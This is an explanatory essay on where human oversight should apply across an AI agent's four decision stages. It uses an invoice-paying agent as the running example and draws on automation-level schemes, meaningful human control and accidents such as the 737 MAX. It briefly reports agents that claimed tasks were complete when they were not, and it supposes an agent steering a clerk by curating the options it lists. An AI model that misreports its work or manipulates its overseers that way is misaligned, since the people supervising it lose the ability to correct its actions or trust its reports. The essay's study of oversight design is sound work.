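# Which stages of an AI agent's decisions human oversight should govern

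## The four stages of an agent's decision

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools that affect the world. Human oversight means people deliberately monitoring such a system and intervening in it to reduce harm. An agent gathers information, analyses it, chooses an action and carries it out. A person can have control at any of these four stages, so whoever deploys the agent has to decide which. It is rarely all four, because an agent that needs a person at every stage saves little work. The vocabulary for discussing this choice is older than today's agents. Engineers and psychologists developed it for remote-controlled submersibles, cockpits and control rooms, and most of it comes from two works, published in 1978 and 2000.

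### Agents and the people who oversee them

Definitions of "agent" differ from field to field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses four properties that earlier definitions share, rather than choosing one definition. An agent works with little human involvement, pursues a high-level goal by breaking it into smaller ones, acts directly on its surroundings through tools, and can handle instructions that leave out many details. To apply these properties to real products, the Index used cruder tests, such as whether a product could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and whether it had write access to a computer, meaning permission to change things as well as read them. Thirty products met these and the Index's other criteria, and thirteen of those were systems for automating office workflows.

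Oversight is urgent because agents have write access to other systems. Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often do harm only once a user acts on their output, while an agent can do harm directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction: agents differ from earlier generative models because they can act on the systems they connect to. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots) inside a loop that observes, plans, calls tools, updates a memory and verifies the outcome.

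An agent that pays a firm's supplier invoices illustrates the four stages. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent starts with information gathering: it reads the email, the contract with the supplier and the supplier register, where the firm keeps bank details. In the analysis stage, it works out what the firm owes and to whom. In the choice stage, it decides whether to pay, query or refuse. If it decides to pay, it sends the transfer in the execution stage.

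Each stage can fail separately. Suppose a supplier agreed to a lower price in March but billed the old price in April. The agent may never open the March amendment, or it may open the amendment and misread it. It may also read the amendment correctly, notice that the bill is too high, and pay in full anyway because it gives more weight to paying on time. The bank statement shows the same overpayment in all three cases, so a reviewer can distinguish them only by seeing the stage where the failure happened. Or the agent might get every earlier stage right and then send the payment twice.

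*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires one or more people to monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Monitoring means continually checking the system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervention includes correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, passing a decision upwards, and retraining or redesigning the system.

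Because the definition requires oversight to be "deliberate", a clerk who happens to notice a strange payment does not meet it. The firm must have given somebody the job, trained them for it and made a place for it in the organisation. Gaube and colleagues also define success by whether harms become less likely and less severe, so having a person in the process is not enough unless outcomes change.

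The same framework separates layers of oversight by what they act on. In the real-time layer, a person corrects or stops a single output, as when a clerk holds one transfer. In the systemic layer, someone looks across many cases. For example, an analyst notices over a quarter that the agent mishandles credit notes and has it retrained. A compliance layer enforces law and contract. The choice of stage matters in every layer, but it matters most in the real-time layer, because the clerk has to be looking at the right stage before the money is sent, while an analyst with good logs can review any stage later.

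### Ten levels between person and machine

The oldest tool for describing how people and machines share control is a list of levels of automation. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank worked at the Man-Machine Systems Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A fully autonomous undersea robot was beyond the technology of the day, so the practical question was how much control to hand over. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), they proposed the levels as a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without a machine that could do everything, along with "supervisory control", in which a person gives tasks to machines and then monitors them.

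A level of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from none of it to all of it without telling anyone. The list of levels is usually condensed, and the right-hand column here applies the condensed version to the decision about one invoice.

| Level | What the computer does | The invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | The clerk decides alone |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Lists every possible response |
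| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows "pay" and "query" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Shows "pay" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Pays once the clerk clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time unless the person vetoes | Pays at five o'clock unless the clerk cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Pays and sends a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Pays; the clerk can look it up |
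| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Pays, and reports only what it classes as unusual |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Pays, with no report |

The steps between levels change different things. From level 2 to level 4, the clerk gets fewer options but still decides and acts. At level 5, a payment is blocked if the clerk goes home without responding, whereas at level 6 it goes through. From level 7 to level 9, the agent's power over the money stays the same, and only the clerk's knowledge of what the agent does declines.

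The condensed list also leaves out details that were clear in the original 1978 table, which ran to three pages. Johnson and colleagues report that the table broke an interaction into elements, including getting the options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it, and that it showed the human's part beside the computer's. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". An invoice agent takes many such steps before it pays anyone, such as choosing which attachment to open and deciding which of two contracts applies, so saying that the whole agent "runs at level 5" is a simplification, and perhaps a misleading one.

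The 1978 scheme and the condensed list also differ at the bottom of the scale. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a case study of software that extracts information from text, describes the lowest levels of the 1978 scheme as those where the person does everything until the computer carries out the decision. At level 1 of the condensed list, the computer gives no help at all. A clerk in the accounts department who makes every decision unaided and then presses a button to send the transfer belongs at the bottom of the older scale, even though a machine handles all of the execution.

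Sheridan later remarked with some surprise on how seriously people had taken the levels, which are still in use. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) reviewed software in which a person and a machine share the work of exploring data in charts. It started from the ten levels and found only five of them in the systems it reviewed. One system had modules at different levels, with one offering several options and another recommending a single next step. Newer scales for agents still use a single series of levels, but name each level after the user's role. Staufer and colleagues used one on which the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer.

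### A level for each stage

A single scale of automation cannot show that a machine may do nearly all of one kind of work and none of another. An invoice agent, for example, might search every mailbox in the firm without help but have no authority to make a payment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by dividing the work into four classes of function: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. In plainer words, these are information gathering, analysis, choice and execution. Each class can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a different level of automation in each.

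The ten levels mostly describe the third stage, and the other three need scales of their own. A hospital system can automate all four stages by drawing attention to a patient's abnormal symptoms, combining them into a diagnosis, recommending a treatment and delivering the drug through an automatic pump. The level of automation at one stage is largely independent of the level at the others. A doctor may accept a wholly automatic diagnosis and choose the treatment without help, or make the diagnosis personally and let software choose the treatment.

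At a low level of automation in gathering, the invoice agent collects every document that mentions the supplier for the clerk to read. At a high level, it decides which documents matter and shows the clerk only those. In analysis, a low level means adding up the invoice lines and marking where they differ from the contract, while a high level means giving one figure and one payee. Execution ranges from the clerk typing the transfer into the bank's website to the agent sending it.

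Parasuraman and colleagues made the effects on human performance the primary criterion for setting the four levels because, in their view, automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them. These effects include mental workload, loss of skill, complacency and situation awareness.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening now and what is likely to happen next. For the clerk, it means knowing which invoices are in progress, why one of them is on hold, and that Friday's payment run will empty the current account. People can lose it without noticing, because they don't need it until something breaks and they have to step in.

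A related hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, describes people doing this with AI systems despite contradictions. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In one, the clerk follows a wrong recommendation, approving a payment although the contract on the desk gives another price. In the other, the clerk misses a problem because the agent raised no warning. The first kind can occur even when the clerk has good situation awareness, because the clerk may know the contract price and assume that the agent has further information.

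Reliability and the cost of a wrong decision or action are the second set of criteria in the scheme, and they can rule out a setting that looked good on the human criteria. Parasuraman and colleagues treated risk as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. A €200 stationery bill that the agent gets wrong once in a hundred times carries an expected loss of €2. An €80,000 invoice with new bank details and a one-in-fifty chance of being fraudulent carries an expected loss of €1,600, which justifies many minutes of a person's time.

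They based their advice for air traffic control on this. Gathering and analysis could be highly automated if the system proved reliable, but choice only where the risk was low. Otherwise the machine should at most suggest an option, level 4 in the list, and leave the controller to act. They added that designers who automate a risky choice beyond that point should keep part of the execution manual, so that a person has a last chance to catch a mistake.

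Applied to invoices, the advice would let the agent pay for stationery by itself but only recommend paying the €80,000. This seems sensible and resembles much current practice, but it depends heavily on the proviso about reliability. A radar display in 2000 had a fixed set of sources, and engineers could measure how often it was wrong. An agent that chooses which emails to open is harder to certify this way, and the person at the third stage sees only what the first two stages let through.

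### When one agent is more automated than another

With four levels instead of one, comparing two systems becomes harder. Human-factors researchers do it with a measure they call the degree of automation, an overall ranking that rests on three postulates, each of which holds with everything else equal:

1. A higher level within a stage is more automation.
2. Automation of a later stage is more automation than automation of an earlier one.
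3. It follows that higher levels combined with more automated stages are more automation.

Four versions of the invoice agent show how far this goes. The table uses only three levels: none, low and high.

| Stage | Reading aid | Assessor | Proposer | Paying agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information gathering | Low: collects every document on the supplier | Low | Low | High: selects what the clerk sees |
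| Analysis | Low: adds up lines, marks differences | High: gives one amount and one payee | None: the clerk works it out | High |
| Choice | None | None | Low: proposes pay, query or refuse | Low: proposes, then waits for approval |
| Execution | None | None | None | High: sends the transfer |

The paying agent clearly has a higher degree of automation than the reading aid, by the third postulate, because its level of automation is higher at every stage. The reading aid also ranks below the assessor, which does the same jobs with a higher level of automation in analysis (first postulate). And it ranks below the proposer, which has the same low level of automation in choice that the reading aid has in analysis (second postulate).

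The scheme cannot rank the assessor against the proposer. The assessor automates an earlier stage than the proposer does, but at a higher level. One postulate favours the assessor and another favours the proposer, and the scheme gives no way to weigh a difference in stage against a difference in level.

Assigning numbers to the levels does not settle which system is more automated, because the order depends on a weight that nobody has a way to measure. If none, low and high score 0, 1 and 2, and the first three stages are weighted 1, 2 and 3 so that later stages count for more, the assessor scores 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 and the proposer scores 1×1 + 1×3 = 4. If the weight of choice is 5 instead of 3, which fits the postulates equally well, the proposer scores 6 and the assessor still scores 5. The degree of automation is therefore a partial ordinal scale. It ranks many pairs of systems but not all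 of them, and it does not measure the distance between systems.

The lack of an order between these two arrangements is a problem because a firm with one clerk faces a choice close to this one. With the assessor, the clerk receives a finished assessment and makes the decision. With the proposer, the clerk makes the assessment and receives a proposed decision. The ranking can't be used to determine which arrangement catches more bad payments, and neither can any general claim that rests on it, such as the lumberjack effect, the claim that more automation helps more when it works and hurts more when it fails. Only a comparison of how people perform at the two stages could settle the question.

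### Where one stage ends and the next begins

People use "approval", "control" and "human in the loop" for quite different arrangements, so the boundaries between the stages need to be defined.

Choice ends and execution begins when the action starts. Approving an action beforehand is control over choice, even when the approval covers a whole plan ("pay these forty invoices, oldest first"). The veto at level 6 is also control over choice, because the clerk who cancels at ten to five is still deciding whether the payment will happen. Watching an action in progress, interrupting it, taking it over and undoing it are all control over execution. For example, the clerk exercises control over execution by stopping the run of forty transfers after the twelfth because the payee names look wrong, or by asking the bank to return those twelve.

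A button that works only before the run begins gives control over choice, even if the vendor labels it "stop". The distinction also has some support in how specialists classify safeguards. Casper and colleagues list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles among their ten for managing the risks of agents. Under Gaube and colleagues' broader definition, halting a process is a form of oversight and belongs at the fourth stage.

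The boundaries between the earlier stages are less clear. Gathering covers what the agent looks for, reads, filters and leaves out, and analysis covers how it interprets the material. Agents blur the line by acting in order to learn. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) borrows the term "epistemic action" from cognitive science for actions that improve the evidence for a later choice, and distinguishes three modes. An agent can acquire missing evidence, as when it fetches the March amendment. It can transform evidence it already has to bring out what matters, for example by setting the invoice beside the purchase order line by line. Or it can probe a system to provoke a revealing response, as it might by sending one cent to a new bank account to see whose name comes back.

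If actions are sorted by purpose, acquiring and probing belong to gathering, and transforming belongs mostly to analysis. The one-cent transfer is also a payment in its effect, since it moves money and the account holder learns from it that a larger sum may follow. Sorting by purpose works well enough for most of what an invoice agent does, but an action taken only to find something out can still need control over choice and execution. There is a separate dispute about whether agents that repeat this loop hundreds of times have stages in any useful sense.

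### From dividing the work to placing the overseer

Parasuraman and colleagues offered the four-stage model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, which is a question about who does the work. Using the model to decide where a person should oversee an agent needs a separate argument, because doing a piece of work is different from having control over it.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions and that a good design can provide a lot of both. He objects that the one-dimensional list treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. A surgical robot, for example, automates a great deal and also gives the surgeon finer control over the incision. An airbag is highly automated and rightly gives people no control,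 because they have no time to use it. One of the failures is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. The designers left it out of the manual and airline pilots weren't trained to override it, so the pilots had very little control over a highly automated system in a setting where they needed it.

Two firms could run invoice agents with identical profiles. Both agents pay first and inform the clerk afterwards, so the level of automation is 7 in both. In one firm the clerk reads the notices each afternoon, knows the suppliers and has the authority to recall a transfer. In the other the notices go to a shared mailbox that nobody opens. Only the first firm has oversight of execution in Gaube and colleagues' sense of the term. Their framework separates a task layer, in which people and the AI system do the job, from an oversight layer, in which people watch over that job. The same clerk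 can belong to both layers. A clerk who types in the transfers that an agent dictates is doing part of the work but may have no control over it.

A person who acts at a later stage may not have more control, even though automating a later stage counts as more automation. Johnson and colleagues point out that fetching the options looks like a lesser task than selecting among them. But if the party that fetches can also filter, and the party that selects has no other way to learn what the options are, it is unclear which of them is in charge. For example, the clerk who approves invoices makes the last choice about every one, but if the agent has left the March amendment out of the file, the clerk will approve the overpayment without knowing it.

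## What makes control over a stage meaningful

A clerk who approves an overpayment because the agent left out the March amendment has some control, since no money moves without the clerk's approval, but that approval does not protect the firm. Researchers have described what is missing in two main ways. One account lists what the overseer needs, and the other, from the debate over autonomous weapons, sets conditions for the whole system of people and machines.

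### What the overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and argue that a person must meet four conditions to do this effectively.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work provides no such power, and neither does a procedure in which nobody acts on the reviewer's objections. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". A working button that halts a whole production line is a real option, even if pressing it is unattractive. A person may be unable to use an override that is available for only a fraction of a second.

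Epistemic access means that the person overseeing the system knows enough about the situation to act well. They need to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to, but their knowledge doesn't have to be complete.

Self-control means that the person can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. For example, overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so uneventful that a normal person's attention drifts, no matter what controls they have.

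Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions and marks down highly ranked applicants of colour makes the outcome worse, even if they meet the other three conditions. A milder case is a recruiter who must correct unfair rankings but also invite only the strongest candidates. A clerk whose bonus depends on paying suppliers promptly has the same kind of conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to keep out people with ill intentions, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

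Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and that an effective overseer must also have fitting intentions. A clerk who knowingly approves payments to a friend's shell company is therefore responsible for the loss but is not an effective overseer. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The four conditions have become a common starting point. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers adopted them. But the conditions are little help in comparing two arrangements that fall short in different ways, which is the usual problem for a firm with one clerk.

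Causal power and epistemic access matter most for the choice of stage. Self-control and intentions depend mainly on the person and the job, so they change little from stage to stage. Causal power depends on where the clerk can intervene, and epistemic access depends on how much the clerk can see of the other stages. A firm can easily provide one without the other, for example by giving the clerk an "approve" button but no link to the contract.

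### Control as a property of the whole system

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand, in the debate over autonomous weapons, that people rather than computers stay in control of decisions to use lethal force. The phrase had wide support but no detailed theory. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) aims to supply one by adapting a theory of free will from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their theory, people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under the influence of a potent drug may not respond to reasons, and someone who acts because of brainwashing responds to someone else's reasons. The paper treats an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derives two necessary conditions for control over it.

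The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the relevant facts. The test for this, taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different. One example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so its answers did not track the animal even though they were right.

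The agent that never opened the March amendment fails the same test, because it would have paid the April bill whether the amendment halved the price or doubled it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count human operators and their interfaces as part of the system, so we can also ask whether the clerk would have decided differently under a different contract. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary would not, so adding that clerk makes the process no more responsive to the agreed price.

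The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then the condition isn't met, because no one person has both kinds of understanding. An invoice agent would have the same gap if its vendor knew that it skipped scanned attachments, but the clerk who expects to be blamed for bad payments did not.

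Both accounts hold that neither a person's presence "in the loop" nor their causal influence is enough. They differ when that person has bad intentions. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly culpable. Sterz and colleagues would call the commander an ineffective overseer.

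The accounts also differ in their emphasis on when people exercise control. Sterz and colleagues mostly describe people who step in when something goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss whether a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, as Peter Asaro holds, or whether careful mission planning can be enough, as Roorda argues. They agree with Roorda that control need not be close in time or space to its effects, but doubt that existing military procedures prepare commanders for this kind of control. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives an example in which people decide a drone swarm's purpose, operating boundaries and morally significant classifications, and leave the individual movements to the drones. Classification belongs to the analysis stage, so people exercise some of this control before the choice stage.

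### The argument for access to earlier stages

The two accounts together support an argument about where control is worth having:

1. Control over a stage matters only if using it can change the outcome.
2. Using it well requires knowing when to use it.
3. At a late stage, that knowledge comes from the earlier stages.
4. So control over a late stage is worth little without independent access to the earlier ones.

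The first premise restates causal power. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as a person's options disappear. The 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone getting into trouble and had up to seven seconds each time to pick an action. The screen showed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed some of them out, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants could also reject every action. In the first nine rounds, the AI always left the correct action available.

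People with one option decided faster and more accurately than the other groups, while people with two did no better than people with six. Narrowing the options therefore improved results only when it left people no real choice. This is partly because the study was designed so that the AI never removed the right answer. If it had, people with one option could not have corrected the mistake. Rejecting every option was not a real alternative because it could not save the drone, and participants did so in fewer than one in fifty decisions.

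The premise is worded as "can change", which is weaker than "does change", so a veto that nobody uses for a year may still be worth having. The change may also come from a rule someone set months earlier, so the premise does not require anyone to be present when the agent acts.

The second premise depends on the word "well". A clerk could refuse every payment above €50,000 without knowing anything about the individual cases. That would stop a large fraud, but also every large honest payment. Power without knowledge can also make things worse. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators overrode the automatic safety system and shut off the emergency pumps because they believed there was too much cooling water. They had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Elish (2019) writes in *Moral Crumple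 Zones* that they "made incorrect decisions because they had incorrect information". She quotes a journalist who said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps running.

The third premise is the weakest, because people know things they did not learn from a machine. Sterz and colleagues count it as effective oversight when an operator sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that someone who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on has meaningful control. The two reactions are much the same, but the operator can see the worker, whereas the other person has only the system's own signal to go on.

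The third premise is true to the extent that people depend on what the agent passes on to them. A clerk may remember without the agent's help that this supplier cut its prices in the spring. But firms buy invoice agents so that clerks can stop reading every document, and clerks often depend on the agents heavily. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires that the relevant cues be available and that the person notice them and interpret them correctly. Training and better screens help people notice and interpret cues, but they cannot reveal an amendment that is missing from the file. Patriot missile crews had a similar problem in 2003, when they fired on friendly aircraft that their system had misclassified.

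Independent access means that the clerk can reach the evidence without relying on the agent's selection. It works best if the clerk looks at the evidence before seeing the agent's answer. Sterz and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people who have seen a system's output mainly notice information that agrees with it.

The argument suggests that late control does little about errors that began earlier, but it is still useful against errors that start late. For example, if the file shows an open dispute with the supplier and the agent proposes to pay anyway, the clerk can catch the mistake from the file alone.

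Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that having a person oversee an agent one case at a time, as assumed so far, cannot be enough. In their example, an agent that manages a professor's correspondence declines meetings for reasons that are sound in each case, but over a week most of its refusals go to students who need supervision. No single refusal shows the problem, and reviewing every refusal would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

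One proposal is to add control before the agent acts. The professor writes down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a case back. After each period of work, the professor inspects what happened and revises the document. This puts control ahead of all four stages, but the argument still applies because the revisions are only as good as the inspection. Baum and colleagues cite a test of live agents in which some reported tasks as complete when the underlying system showed that they were not. A professor who revises the rules based on such reports has the same problem as the approving clerk.

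### Counting the errors each control catches

How much these limits matter depends on where errors begin. In an invented example, a firm's agent handles 1,000 invoices and 40 go wrong. The firm can afford only one of two controls. In the first, a clerk approves each payment based on the agent's file. In the second, the clerk checks the payment's bank details against the supplier register without the agent's help, and holds the payment if they differ. Most gathering errors in this firm involve wrong bank details, so the second control catches 90% of them, but it catches no other errors.

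| Stage where the error begins | Errors | Caught by approving payments | Caught by checking the register |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information gathering | 16 | 10%, or 1.6 | 90%, or 14.4 |
| Analysis | 12 | 25%, or 3 | 0 |
| Choice | 8 | 75%, or 6 | 0 |
| Execution | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 10.6 | 14.4 |

The approver can stop any payment for any reason but still catches fewer errors than someone who compares account numbers. Neither catches execution errors, because both act before the transfer.

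Suppose the same 40 errors were divided differently, with 4 in gathering, 8 in analysis, 24 in choice and 4 in execution. The approver would catch 0.4 + 2 + 18 = 20.4 errors and the register check would catch 3.6. The approver would now be the better control, even though the clerk is no more careful than before and the check is no worse.

In general, if N is the number of errors that begin at a stage and c is the share of them that a control catches, then:

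errors caught = the sum of N × c over the four stages

With the catch rates above, the register check catches more errors than the other control whenever 0.8 × (gathering errors) is greater than 0.25 × (analysis errors) + 0.75 × (choice errors). The two sides of this comparison are 12.8 and 9 for the first split, and 3.2 and 20 for the second. A firm that used both controls would catch between 23.4 and 25 errors under the first split, depending on how often both caught the same gathering error.

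Splitting the catch rate into two factors shows the role of the third premise. Let v be the share of errors that leave something the person can see, and u the share of those visible errors that the person recognises and stops, so c = v × u. The approver's 10% catch rate for gathering errors might come from v = 20% and u = 50%. Even a clerk with u = 100% would then catch only 20% of the 16 gathering errors, or 3.2, when working from the same file. If the original clerk had direct access to the documents, v might rise to 80%, and with u still at 50% the clerk would catch 6.4.

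The formula leaves out severity, false alarms and reviewers' time, which could reverse the ranking. It counts €40 paid twice for stationery the same as €80,000 sent to a fraudster. If the average choice error cost ten times as much as any other, approval would prevent more loss than the register check even under the first split. An approver who wrongly held 5% of the 960 good invoices would delay 48 legitimate payments to catch 10.6 bad ones. Approving 1,000 invoices at three minutes each takes 50 hours, while comparing account numbers at thirty seconds each takes a little over eight.

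The catch rates may also fall over time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests to verify an agent's steps may start approving by rule of thumb, so a clerk who catches 75% of choice errors on Monday may catch far fewer by Friday.

The share of errors that begins at each stage is probably the hardest figure to obtain, because the bank statement looks the same wherever the error began. A firm could estimate it by tracing a sample of known bad payments back through the agent's records to the first error.

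### Blame without control

In the calculation, a human decision has value only for the errors it stops, and not everyone accepts that. At the seminar that Langer and colleagues describe, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed human agency, autonomy and accountability among the possible aims of oversight, alongside reducing risk. Some opponents of autonomous weapons believe it is wrong in principle for a machine, however advanced, to control whether a person lives or dies. Similarly, one might think an approver who catches no errors still contributes something, because a person made the decision and can answer for it.

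In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, because the operator protects the technology from blame as a car's crumple zone protects the driver from the force of a crash.

Three Mile Island is one of her cases. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error. But the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters, and the designers had built a control room that did not show the operators what they needed to know.

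Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. At the most extreme angle, the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning restarted whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news coverage focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation.

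These cases do not show that the operators were blameless. Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information and time to recover, at least at first. She chose her accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. Her subject is also public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and the blame went to the manufacturer and its software instead of the technicians. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, investigators had spent months studying the causes.

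Still, an approver who cannot see the March amendment could easily become a crumple zone. The clerk's name is on the approval, and the mistake will be obvious to anyone who later compares the invoice with the contract. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns of the same danger when agents pass tasks along a chain and a firm inserts a human expert only to absorb liability.

People in this position may blame themselves too. In the last round of the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, every available action led to a crash, so participants with six options had no more power to prevent it than participants with one. Those with six still felt more responsible, apparently just because they had more options.

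The crumple zone is a good argument against the claim that approval secures responsibility. If responsibility requires causal power and knowledge, a person who lacks them cannot be responsible. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* repeats a distinction between several kinds of responsibility gap, including one where nobody is to blame and one where nobody is able to prevent the harm. A powerless approver appears to close the first gap but still cannot prevent the harm.

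The reply is less effective against the claim about legitimacy. Someone can think that only a person may sentence a defendant without believing that judges make fewer errors, so counting errors cannot refute the view. But a judge who reads only a machine's summary and can impose only one sentence has hardly made the decision. Even on this view, the person needs real alternatives and enough knowledge to choose between them.

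A human can also be answerable for what an agent does without the person who clicks being blamed. Baum and colleagues separate blame from answerability, the duty to explain and justify. They hold that the person who delegates work to an agent owes this explanation even without being at fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. For the invoice agent, that person is more likely to be the finance manager who decided what the agent reads and how much it may pay than the clerk who approves the payments.

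## Control over information gathering

A person controls information gathering by deciding which sources the agent may consult, which of them it trusts, what it filters out, and when it stops looking. These decisions determine what evidence the later stages will work with. A finance manager could require the invoice agent to search the contract archive, take bank details only from the supplier register, ignore advertising attached to invoices, and keep searching until it has every amendment to the contract. The manager can set these rules months before an invoice arrives.

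Seeing an agent's sources gives a person less control than being able to direct its search. A clerk who gets a list of the eleven documents behind a proposed payment may usefully notice that none of them is an amendment. But unless the clerk can send the agent back to the archive or search it personally, the only remedy is to refuse the payment. The list also leaves out anything the agent never opened.

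Control over analysis starts once the evidence is in the file. For example, adding a March contract amendment to the file is gathering, while deciding whether it covers an April delivery is analysis. Deciding which source to trust can fall under either stage. A rule that the register always outranks an email is control over gathering, because it applies regardless of what the email contains, but weighing a particular email against a register entry is analysis.

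*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) argues that what an agent can observe determines what it can know, verify and trust enough to act on. It also distinguishes where a failure becomes visible from where it began. For example, if an agent overpays because a document was missing, a firm that looks only at the overpayment may tighten its payment controls instead of addressing the missing document.

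### Choosing from the agent's menu

Suppose the agent offers the clerk three options for the April invoice: pay today, pay on the due date, or pay in two instalments. Nobody hurries the clerk, and the agent does exactly what the clerk picks. All three options involve paying the old price in full, so the clerk controls the timing of the payment but not the amount.

Adding "query the price" to the options the agent lists would do little good by itself, because a clerk who has not seen the March amendment has no reason to choose that option. The agent therefore influences the result through the facts it supplies as well as the options it lists.

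If there are ten possible responses, the clerk, knowing all the facts, could rank them from first to tenth. Given the full list, the clerk would choose the first. Given only three options selected by the agent, the clerk would choose the best of those, which could be as low as the eighth. An agent that knew the ranking could get any of the top eight chosen by listing it with two that the clerk likes less. The clerk would choose freely every time, but the agent would determine the outcome. A filter that drops old correspondence could also remove the best options by accident.

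Choosing from a list that someone else wrote does not necessarily leave a person powerless. Diners in a restaurant keep some control because they know roughly what other food exists, can ask for something else and can leave. The clerk needs equivalent ways to add an option, reach the evidence behind the list and reject everything on it. The ability to reject the whole list is the easiest to provide but the least useful here, because the clerk would have to suspect the overpayment before using it.

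### One sensor and two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show what can happen when a fault occurs in information gathering and people can correct for it at execution. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains in its review that the MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, these engines made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. The aircraft had a sensor on each side to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used the reading from only one.

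MCAS worked in manual flight with the flaps up. When the reading passed a threshold, the software could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which took about nine seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they let go. To disable it, they had to set two cutout switches on the central stand.

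Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement left sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The sequence below comes from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

| Time from lift-off | Events | What the crew had to go on |
| --- | --- | --- |
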